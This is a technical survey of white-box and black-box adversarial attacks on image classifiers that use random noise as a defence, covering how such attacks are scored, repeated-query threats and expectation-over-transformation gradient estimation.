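# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on neural networks that use random noise as a defence

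## Adversarial attacks and networks that add noise

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known examples are photographs. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a picture of a king penguin that a standard network labels a chihuahua after a change too faint to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first described the effect in deep networks, and a long contest between attacks and defences followed. One family of defences uses stochastic networks, which are classifiers that draw fresh random numbers on each run and use them to disturb the image, the network's weights or the signals between its layers. The same image can therefore get different answers on different runs. A draw is one sample of the random numbers together with the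 resulting output.

Tiny changes to an input can do so much damage because their effects add up across many values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by a small amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if $\epsilon$ is 3% of the pixel range, the sum moves by about 92 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$. With weights of similar size, it is about 1.7 times the average weight. This difference explains why a network can fail under attack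 yet tolerate random noise, even when the defender adds noise much larger than the attacker's perturbation.

### How much the attacker may change

The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that the attacker is allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a set $S$ of permitted perturbations $\delta$ around each image. Nearly all the work on noise defences measures $\delta$ in one of two ways:

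$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it over many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

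Most experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet has 1.2 million training and 50,000 validation images, in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets the budgets at 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) and 0.5 ($\ell_2$) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent, because an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

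Attacks on ImageNet take a lot of computation, so researchers often test on only part of the dataset. They choose different parts, so their accuracies can't be compared directly. Xie and colleagues used 5,000 images that all their undefended networks classified correctly, which makes the starting accuracy 100%. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) used 100 of the 1,000 classes for its main experiments.

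An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are harder to carry out and easier to defend against. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used targeted attacks on ImageNet because its classes include many dog breeds, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

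### Gradient attacks on a deterministic network

The two basic gradient attacks raise the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the quantity that training lowers. It is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a low probability to the true class $y$ of image $x$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how the loss depends on each weight, can equally compute how it depends on each pixel value. The result is the gradient $\nabla_x L$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses it once:

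$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Each value moves up or down by the full budget. If the loss were exactly linear in $x$, no other perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget could raise it further. Real losses curve, and a gradient taken at the original image can be a poor guide to the far edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

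$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips any value that differs from its original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. A second clip keeps the values within the valid pixel range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within a budget of 8 and took steps of size 2, with seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven such steps can move a value by 14, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and still change direction.

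The same team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss, and the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Those experiments used deterministic networks, where the loss surface stays the same throughout the attack. A stochastic network draws new noise at each step, so the attacker computes each gradient on a different loss surface.

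PGD also gave defenders their most durable tool, adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones, or from a mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by giving the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images equal weight. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and wrote the aim as a contest between the weights and the perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

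Several noise defences also use adversarial training. A fair test of the noise therefore needs a comparison with the same architecture, trained the same way but without noise. Otherwise, the measured effect of the noise includes the effect of adversarial training.

### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Attackers differ in their access to the particular model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither the architecture nor the weights. In a score-based attack, each query returns the probability or score of every class, so the attacker can find a useful direction in which to change the image by making small changes and comparing the scores. In a label-only attack, each query returns only the predicted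 class, which most small changes don't alter. A transfer attack may need no queries to the target. The attacker trains or borrows another network, computes adversarial examples on it, and sends them to the target. They often work there too, since models with different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker of a stochastic network knows its architecture, its weights and the distribution of its noise, "but not test-time randomness". The attacker can run a private copy of the network as often as desired and inspect every noise draw, but must choose the perturbation before the network draws the noise for the real prediction. The defender does not know that draw in advance either.

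The random draw is a legitimate secret by the standard in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker with query access should be unable to extract it. Noise that is drawn once and reused could fail this standard, because repeated queries might reveal it. If the noise is drawn independently for each query, knowing one draw does not help an attacker predict the next. An attack may work on some draws and fail on others, so whether it counts as a success depends on how the evaluation scores random outputs.

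### Where the noise enters

Let $f(x; z)$ be the network's output on image $x$ when the random numbers are $z$. The average over infinitely many draws, $\mathbb{E}_z[f(x; z)]$, is a deterministic function called the expected classifier. Some defences use a single draw, while others approximate the expected classifier by averaging a handful. The designs below date from 2018 to 2021, though two first circulated as preprints in late 2017.

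The simplest place for noise is the image. In randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues take an ordinary classifier $f$ and build from it a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ picks most often under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Strictly, $g$ is an expected classifier in which each draw casts one vote, and randomness enters only because nobody can count infinitely many votes. Smoothing comes with a proof, which most noise defences lack. If $f$ picks the top class with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$, then no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below

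$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, also add Gaussian noise to the input, but they answer each query from one draw, $M(x + \nu v)$, where $M$ is the model, $v$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\nu$ sets its size. They intended the defence for online services and decided against voting over several draws because it multiplies the computation for every prediction and because a steadier answer helps the attacker estimate the gradient.

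Other designs put the noise inside the network. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed Random Self-Ensemble, which places a noise layer, $h \to h + \eta$, before each convolution and adds up the class probabilities from several noise draws. The benefit levelled off at about ten draws. The network must also be trained with the noise. When the team added noise only at prediction time, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was about 20%.

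Choosing the noise level for every layer by hand is awkward, and Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose it. They replace each value $v_i$ of a layer's weights, of its activations (the signals a layer passes on) or of the input by

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values themselves and $\alpha$ is a learned coefficient, by default one per layer. Ordinary training drives $\alpha$ almost to zero, since noise gets in the way of fitting the data, so the method depends on adversarial training. Even then the noise settles unevenly. In a 20-layer network with noise on the weights, $\alpha$ came out at 0.146 in the first convolution and 0.771 in the fifth, but at 0.008 or less in each of the last six. Most of that network is close to deterministic.

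Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) designed *Learn2Perturb* to prevent this shrinkage. They add noise $\theta_l \cdot \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ to the activations of layer $l$, with a separate learned scale for each element. A loss term encourages larger scales, and a lower bound keeps each one above zero. Training alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the noise scales.

The weights of a Bayesian neural network are random, drawn from a learned distribution instead of fixed at single learned values. In *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), every run samples new weights $w = \mu + \exp(s) \odot \eta$, where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\mu$ and $s$ are learned for each weight, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. Adv-BNN also uses adversarial training.

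Noise need not be something one adds. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, delete activations at random and favour the large ones for survival. In a layer with activations $h_j$, they draw $r$ times with replacement, with probabilities

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

set to zero every activation that never came up, and divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, $1-(1-p_j)^r$. Take $r = 100$. An activation with $p_j = 0.01$ survives 63% of the time and grows by a factor of 1.6 when it does; one with $p_j = 0.001$ survives less than 10% of the time and grows more than tenfold. The rescaling keeps each activation's average unchanged within its layer. It does not do the same for the whole network, because the layers that follow are nonlinear. Since the large signals mostly survive, the method works on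 a network that somebody has already trained. Defensive dropout, which *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) sets beside it, ignores magnitude and drops activations in training as well as at prediction.

The last family transforms the image at random. Xie and colleagues enlarge a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then place it at a random position and pad it with zeros to 331 × 331. Each prediction uses one of the 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining.

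### Why designers expected noise to help

Random noise was expected to help largely by making the attacker's search harder. Xie and colleagues reasoned that a many-step attack fits its perturbation closely to one exact network, so resizing the image unpredictably should disrupt that fit. Liu and colleagues wrote that the noise in Random Self-Ensemble would "perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks". In a query attack, the attacker compares the outputs for two nearly identical images. If each output has its own noise, the difference between them may be mostly noise, and Qin and colleagues based their defence on this.

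These arguments concern how hard adversarial examples are to find, not whether the noise removes any. An attacker with enough computing time can average the gradient over many draws of the noise before each step, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT), and the noise may then only slow the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore list randomness among the ways a defence can obfuscate its gradients, which means making them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

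A second set of arguments is based on the claim that noise changes the classifier itself. Dhillon and colleagues drew on game theory, where the best strategy in a zero-sum game is generally random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. This result supports randomising in the best way, but it doesn't show that pruning activations is close to optimal.

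Liu and colleagues argued from smoothness. For small noise, the average loss that training minimises is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell(f_\eta)] \approx \ell(f_0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_\eta\, \ell(f_0)\big),$$

the ordinary loss $\ell(f_0)$ plus a penalty on its curvature. They read the penalty as a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. That step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. And if the benefit comes from training with noise, some of it should survive when the noise is off at prediction.

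The strongest argument compares output distributions. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) proved in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* that if a network adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at some layer, its output distributions for the clean and the attacked image differ by at most an amount proportional to $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$. Here $\Delta$ is the most the attacker can change that layer's values before noise is added. At the input, $\Delta$ is the $\ell_2$ budget; deeper in the network it can be much larger, which weakens the bound. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts the bound to a quarter, but more noise also lowers accuracy on clean images, so a defender cannot raise $\sigma$ freely.

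Designers often made both kinds of argument at once, and an experiment that reports only higher accuracy under attack does not show which one explains the improvement. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) quotes Xie and colleagues' case for randomization and challenges it by comparing random defences with deterministic versions of the same defences.

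## What counts as a successful attack on a random classifier

One prediction is enough to tell whether an attack on a deterministic network worked, but a stochastic network can classify the same image differently from one run to the next. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, concluded that it no longer makes sense to speak of a set of adversarial examples for such a network. Each attacked image has only a probability of fooling it, and the success rate over a test set varies between runs. Evaluators need a rule for deciding from those probabilities whether an attack succeeded, and the rules in use can give opposite results for the same image.

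### Four criteria

Let $p$ be the probability that the network classifies an attacked image correctly on one draw of the noise. Under the one-draw criterion, the attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the image on a single draw, which happens with probability $1-p$. Under the vote criterion, the network combines $n$ draws into one prediction, by majority vote or by averaging the class scores, and the attack succeeds if that prediction is wrong. The expected-classifier criterion is the limit of the vote criterion as $n$ goes to infinity, where the outcome is no longer random. Under the repeated-attempt criterion, the attacker submits the image $N$ times and succeeds if the network misclassifies it at least once, which happens with probability $1-p^N$ if the draws are independent.

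Suppose the network classifies an attacked image correctly on 60% of draws and picks the same wrong class on the other 40%. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time on a single draw. In a vote of 101 draws, the average number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The attack succeeds only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which happens about 2% of the time. It always fails against the expected classifier. But if the network uses one draw per prediction and the attacker has ten tries, the attack succeeds with probability $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. The table compares this image with one that the network rarely misclassifies and one that it usually misclassifies.

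| Criterion | Correct on 98% of draws | Correct on 60% of draws | Correct on 40% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 2% | 40% | 60% |
| Majority vote of 101 draws | almost 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Expected classifier | attack fails | attack fails | attack succeeds |
| At least one error in ten one-draw attempts | 18% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Voting over more random draws makes the network's most frequent answer more likely to win. With two classes, the vote will usually be right for an image that the network classifies correctly on 60% of draws and wrong for one it classifies correctly on 40%, so extra draws can raise or lower accuracy under attack. With more than two classes, the true class may need less than half the votes. An image classified correctly on 40% of draws will usually still win the vote if the errors divide evenly among three wrong classes, since each of those gets only 20%.

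A majority vote over random draws and an average of their predicted probabilities can also disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class gets a probability of 0.55 on 60% of draws and 0.05 on the rest. It wins the vote, but its average probability is only 0.35, so the averaged prediction is wrong. The term "the expected classifier" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies what is averaged.

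Published defences differ widely in how many draws they combine. Sharad and colleagues compared three defences that randomise the image. One averages the predictions for 30 random crops, and another takes a vote over 10,000 random points near the image. Their own design, which adds random noise to every pixel and then simplifies the image, uses a single draw, whereas the 10,000-point vote comes close to the expected classifier. A difference in accuracy between these two therefore reflects the number of draws as well as the kind of noise.

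### Stopping at the first error

Many attacks check the network's prediction after each step and stop as soon as it is wrong. On a deterministic network this only saves time. On a stochastic one it gives the attack a new chance at every step, whether or not the perturbation is doing anything. Suppose the network misreads an image on 2% of draws and the attack makes no progress at all. If the evaluator checks one draw after each of 100 steps and counts the first error as a success, the probability of declaring the image broken is

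$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

If a classifier mislabels an image on 2% of random draws, an attack that makes one draw per step will almost certainly produce at least one error within 1,000 steps. A fresh draw on the same image would still be wrong only 2% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 draws would almost never be wrong. An evaluator who counts the attack as a success because of that one error has measured success over repeated attempts but reported it as success on a single draw.

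The solution is to save the attacked image and score it on fresh draws of the noise. But this may underestimate an attack that stops at its first error, because a lucky draw can end the search while the image still fools the classifier on only a few draws. More steps might have raised the error rate from 2% to 90%. It is better to run the attack for its full number of steps, or to stop it only after checking the image on many draws.

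Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found a related problem when they tested random defences with AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks. One of the four, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images lie on or very near the boundary between two classes, and a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the error. On one classifier with a random component, FAB left accuracy at 63%, while the best gradient attack in the set cut it to 12%. Croce and Hein took this as confirmation that FAB is unsuitable for random defences, and they did not run it on the other two they tested.

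Choosing the best of several attacks can reintroduce the first-error bias. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it, which is sound for a deterministic network. But if each attack gets one draw on a stochastic network, every extra attack adds another chance for a random error to count as a success. Croce and Hein instead classified each attacked image five times, kept the version that the network misclassified most often, and then computed robust accuracy on the selected images. This final accuracy needs to be computed from new draws. Suppose three attacks each produce an image with a true error rate of 40%. With five draws per image, the highest of the three observed error rates averages 58%, so reusing the selection draws would overstate the attack's success rate by 18 percentage points.

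### Judging success against the expected classifier

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argued that only the expected classifier gives a fair verdict. Their own defence cleans each image in 1,500 small random steps before an ordinary classifier sees it. They defined the defended classifier as the expected classifier $F$, which in practice they had to estimate from a finite number of draws:

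$$\hat F_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x;z_i).$$

Here $f$ gives the logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest average logit.

Earlier evaluations by both attackers and defenders had mostly used either one draw or the 10 to 30 draws that the attack already needed to estimate its gradient. Hill and colleagues called this "not sound", because $\hat F_n$ can misclassify an image that $F$ classifies correctly when $n$ is small. In their experiments, the predicted class of many such images kept changing with about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. They argued that an attack should count as successful only if the evaluator has used enough draws for $\hat F_n$ to approximate $F$ closely.

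Using 150 draws at every step of an attack would take a lot of computation, so they used 150 only to decide whether the defence had failed. They first classified the unattacked image with 150 draws and counted a wrong answer as a failure of the defence. If the answer was right, they ran 50 attack steps, each with 15 draws to compute the gradient and a provisional label. Whenever the provisional label was wrong, they classified the current image again with 150 draws, and they counted the attack as successful only if that answer was wrong too. Even so, one pass over the CIFAR-10 test set took about two and a half days on four graphics cards.

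A rough calculation shows how much the second check helps. Suppose there are only two classes and each draw has a 60% chance of being correct throughout the attack. A majority vote of 15 draws is then wrong 21% of the time, so at least one wrong label in 50 steps is practically certain. If a second vote of 151 draws must confirm each wrong label, the chance of a false success falls to about 7%. For an image at 55%, it is still about 85%. Hill and colleagues saw signs of such false successes when they let attacks run for much longer. Most successes came within the first 50 steps, and they thought some of the later ones were probably due to leftover randomness in the 150-draw check.

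The figure of 150 draws is therefore specific to their defence and the length of their attacks, and other networks may need more or fewer. In a two-class vote, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50%. Reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to 1% takes about 130 draws for an image at 60%, about 540 at 55% and about 13,500 at 51%. No fixed number is enough for every image, because a strong attack can push images right up to the boundary. A final check on fresh draws after the attack has ended carries only its own chance of error, not one that accumulates over the attack's steps.

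Whether the expected classifier is the right target depends on what the defender deploys. Hill and colleagues defined their defence as an average, so their rule fits it. Qin and colleagues designed theirs to answer each query from one random draw, so users never see the expected classifier's output. If an image is classified correctly on 60% of draws, the expected-classifier criterion would record no successful attack, but the service would be wrong on 40% of queries. One-draw scoring gives an unbiased estimate of that risk, as long as the evaluator uses a fresh draw and tests only once. Hill and colleagues' argument is strongest against evaluations that test repeatedly and keep the worst result.

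Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a successful attack on a random classifier. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, call this a longstanding debate and split measured robustness into a part that remains when the random numbers are fixed and a part due to randomness.

### Attackers who can try again

If a network has any chance of misclassifying an image, an attacker who submits that image often enough will eventually get an error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues built a threat model on this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* and named it the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker resubmits the same image and needs to know only the predicted class.

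They compare the stochastic network with its fixed-seed version, which reuses the same random numbers for every prediction. Let $q$ be 1 if the fixed-seed version classifies the image correctly and 0 if it does not. The defender picked the seed at random, so the average of $q$ over possible seeds is $p$. The fixed-seed version gives the same answer however often the attacker asks, while the stochastic network survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $p^N$. Therefore

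$$p^N \le p = \mathbb{E}_{\text{seed}}[q],$$

and for $N$ above 1 the stochastic network does strictly worse whenever $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Lucas and colleagues state the inequality as $p^N \le q$ for each image, which is too strong. If the chosen seed happens to misread the image, $q$ is 0 and the stochastic network has the better chance. The advantage of a fixed seed holds on average over seeds.

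The experiment ran a classifier trained for randomized smoothing on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The resulting labels were shuffled into groups of $n$, and the most common label in each group counted as one prediction. With $n = 100$, this gives 1,000 predictions per image. The share of correct predictions estimates $p$, the chance that a single prediction is correct, and $p^N$ is the chance that the classifier is correct on all $N$ attempts. The fixed-seed version needed only one prediction per image for each $n$. As the number of attempts grew, the stochastic version became less accurate than the fixed-seed version at every $n$ tested, including 100.

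The test images carried no adversarial perturbation, so the experiment measures how often noise alone makes the classifier fail over repeated queries. An attacker who also perturbed the image would probably need fewer attempts. Taking a majority vote over more draws increases the number of attempts needed, but the attack can still succeed. For the image that the network reads correctly on 60% of draws, an attacker facing a vote of 101 draws has almost a one in five chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and nearly a nine in ten chance within a hundred.

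A fixed seed protects only against repeated submissions of the same input, since an attacker who alters a few pixels may get a different answer. An attacker who learns the seed can also tailor the perturbation to those particular random numbers, although in white-box tests of smoothing this made little difference once a prediction combined about five draws. Smoothing also loses its proof of robustness, which requires a valid random sample of the noise.

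#### When retrying is realistic

Lucas and colleagues restrict the threat to settings where queries are easy to make and carry little risk, and where fooling the model once brings a high reward. A website's filter for banned images could fit, if a rejected upload has no consequences for the sender and a single accepted copy is enough. The defender can limit attempts per account or block repeated uploads, but a group of attackers can share the work, and slightly altered copies are harder to recognise.

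Failure can also be costly. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and each failed attempt exposes the attacker with probability $c$, which ends the attack. If the attacker otherwise continues until something works, the overall chance of success is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)c}.$$

If a perturbation works on 40% of draws ($s = 0.4$) and failures carry no risk of exposure, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of success drops to 87% if one failure in ten exposes the attacker, and to 40% if every failure does. For a perturbation that works on only 2% of draws, the one-in-ten risk cuts the overall chance to 17%. Randomness is much more useful to the defender when failures risk exposure, because an attacker who cannot see the coming draw cannot tell which submission will work.

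Some attackers need the same perturbation to work every time. An image that fools a randomised network on 40% of noise draws has only a 0.01% chance of fooling it ten times in a row, whereas a deterministic network that misclassifies the image once will misclassify it every time.

Sharad and colleagues formalised a threat model in which the attacker may query the classifier freely while preparing, but may submit only one attacked image for each original. They introduced this limit so that an attacker could not inflate the success rate by submitting trivial variations of one successful image. The limit also rules out the Nag Factor, so a low success rate under these rules does not show that a service that allows retries is safe.

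### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate counts only the images that it classified correctly beforehand, and gives the share that the attack turned into errors. For a deterministic network, with images that were already wrong counted as failures of the defence,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

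where clean accuracy is the accuracy on unattacked images. A network with 95% clean accuracy and a 45% attack success rate keeps 52% of all images. One with 80% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate keeps 48%, although its attack success rate looks better.

The choice of denominator matters for noise defences because noise often lowers clean accuracy. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) analyse a toy problem in which the input is one number, drawn from a bell curve around $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other. The classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance 1, without retraining the classifier. For an attack budget of 0.5, their formulas give an attack success rate of 18% without the defence and 14% with it. But the defence also lowers clean accuracy from 84% to 71%, and the share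 of all inputs classified correctly under attack from 69% to 61%. Gao and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the share of originally correct inputs that survive the attack, so readers can't infer the denominator from the name.

On a stochastic network, whether an image counts as "originally correct" depends on chance. Suppose the network classifies every unattacked image correctly on 90% of draws. If an evaluator selects the images it gets right on one draw and tests them again unchanged, 10% will be misclassified and count as successful attacks. With ten attempts per image, the figure rises to 65%. Running the whole procedure with a perturbation of zero shows how much of a reported success rate comes from the noise alone. A stable vote on the clean image, such as the 150-draw check of Hill and colleagues, removes most of the problem.

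### What a report has to state

Very different networks can have the same average accuracy over a test set. Suppose one network classifies each of 10,000 attacked images correctly on 60% of draws, while another is always right on 6,000 of them and always wrong on the rest. Both have a one-draw robust accuracy of 60%. A majority vote over 101 draws raises the first network's accuracy to 98%. If the attacker instead gets ten one-draw attempts and needs only one error, that accuracy falls to 0.6%. The second network's accuracy stays at 60% in both cases.

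Repeating the evaluation and reporting the standard deviation hardly helps to distinguish the two networks. The first network's accuracy would vary by only about half a percentage point between runs, because the chance errors on 10,000 images largely cancel. Croce and Hein gave the mean and standard deviation over five runs for each random defence, and one noisy ensemble scored 45.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The average is therefore stable, but we can't tell from these figures how many individual images are close to a coin toss.

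Gao and colleagues reported no error bars, on the grounds that each of their predictions was already a majority vote over 500 draws. Repeating such a vote would give the same result for most images, but a label that the classifier gives an image on 51% of draws would still fail to win a majority about a third of the time. The choice of test images, 1,000 from ImageNet, adds uncertainty that more draws can't remove. For a success rate near 40%, the standard error from this choice is about 1.5 percentage points.

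To interpret a result, readers need to know how many random draws went into each prediction, whether the network combined them by voting or averaging, how often the evaluator repeated the test, and how much the results varied across runs and across images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds to this list clean accuracy and a statement of what the attacker knows about the randomness. Variation across images is most often missing. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the same complaint about robustness testing in general, because a figure such as 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

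Sharad and colleagues came close to what is needed by repeating each experiment 200 times and plotting the estimated probability of error for each of 100 attacked images per attack. A reader can use these estimates to calculate the one-draw error and the chance of at least one error in $N$ attempts, and to approximate the result of a vote. Estimating the chance of success over many attempts takes far more data, however. An image with no errors in 200 draws could still have a true error rate of 1.5%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 78% chance of success.

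## The expected gradient and how attackers estimate it

A perturbation must work on noise the attacker has not seen to be useful against a stochastic network. A step of ordinary PGD that raises the loss on one draw of the noise may lower it on the next, so expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws before each step. Athalye and colleagues took the method from 2017 work on adversarial examples that survive random image transformations and applied it to defences that randomise the network as well as the image.

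### Why an attacker can average gradients

The attacker wants to raise the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_z[L(f(x;z),y)]$, and so needs its gradient with respect to the image $x$. If the noise $z$ has density $p(z)$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z[L(f(x;z),y)] = \nabla_x\!\int\! L(f(x;z),y)\,p(z)\,dz = \int\! \nabla_x L(f(x;z),y)\,p(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_x L(f(x;z),y)].$$

The middle step moves the derivative inside the integral. For a defence with finitely many settings, such as the 12,528 combinations of size and position in the resizing defence of Xie and colleagues, the integral is a sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For continuous noise, the step also requires that the gradients not be too large too often, a condition that ordinary networks with Gaussian noise meet. The step remains valid despite the kinks in common activation functions, because an input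 almost never lands exactly on one.

The step fails if the output jumps. The attacker cares about the error rate, but on any single draw of the noise the network is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters that. The gradient is therefore zero on every draw, and so is the average, even though the error rate itself changes smoothly with the image. Attackers average the gradient of a smooth loss instead, and the choice of loss matters a good deal.

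The step also fails if the distribution of the noise depends on the image. This happens in Stochastic Activation Pruning, the defence of Dhillon and colleagues, which prunes each activation with a probability that depends on the activation's size. The full gradient then has a second term, $\mathbb{E}_z[L\,\nabla_x \log p(z;x)]$, which accounts for how changing the image changes the probability of each pruning. Backpropagation through the surviving activations leaves this term out. An average of such gradients is therefore slightly wrong however many draws it includes, but attacks that used it still broke the defence.

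### The attack step by step

In practice the attacker replaces the expectation with an average over $m$ draws:

$$\hat g_m(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(x;z_j),y).$$

This estimate is correct on average, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{m}$ times that of a single gradient. PGD with EOT uses it as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the perturbation budget.
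2. Draw fresh random numbers $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and compute the gradient of the loss at the current image for each.
3. Average the $m$ gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the average's sign, then clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $k$ steps are complete.

The attack needs $k \times m$ gradient computations per image, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. With 100 steps and 20 draws, that is 2,000 computations per image, or 20 million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

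The time this takes depends on the graphics card's memory. The steps have to run one after another, but the draws within each step are independent. A card with enough memory can process all the draws in a step at once, so the attack takes about as long as $k$ ordinary steps. If the card is already full, as Gao and colleagues point out, the attacker has to work through all $k \times m$ computations in turn. They use this product to compare attacks that require the same amount of computation. The product doesn't measure the defence's strength because, as Athalye and colleagues argue, a defence that only makes an attack ten times slower is no more robust.

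### How often the estimate gets the sign right

An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so an estimation error matters only if it flips the sign. If a pixel's gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 over the noise, and the average of $m$ draws follows a normal distribution, then that average has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 54% for one draw, 69% for 25 and 84% for 100. Reaching 99% takes about 540 draws.

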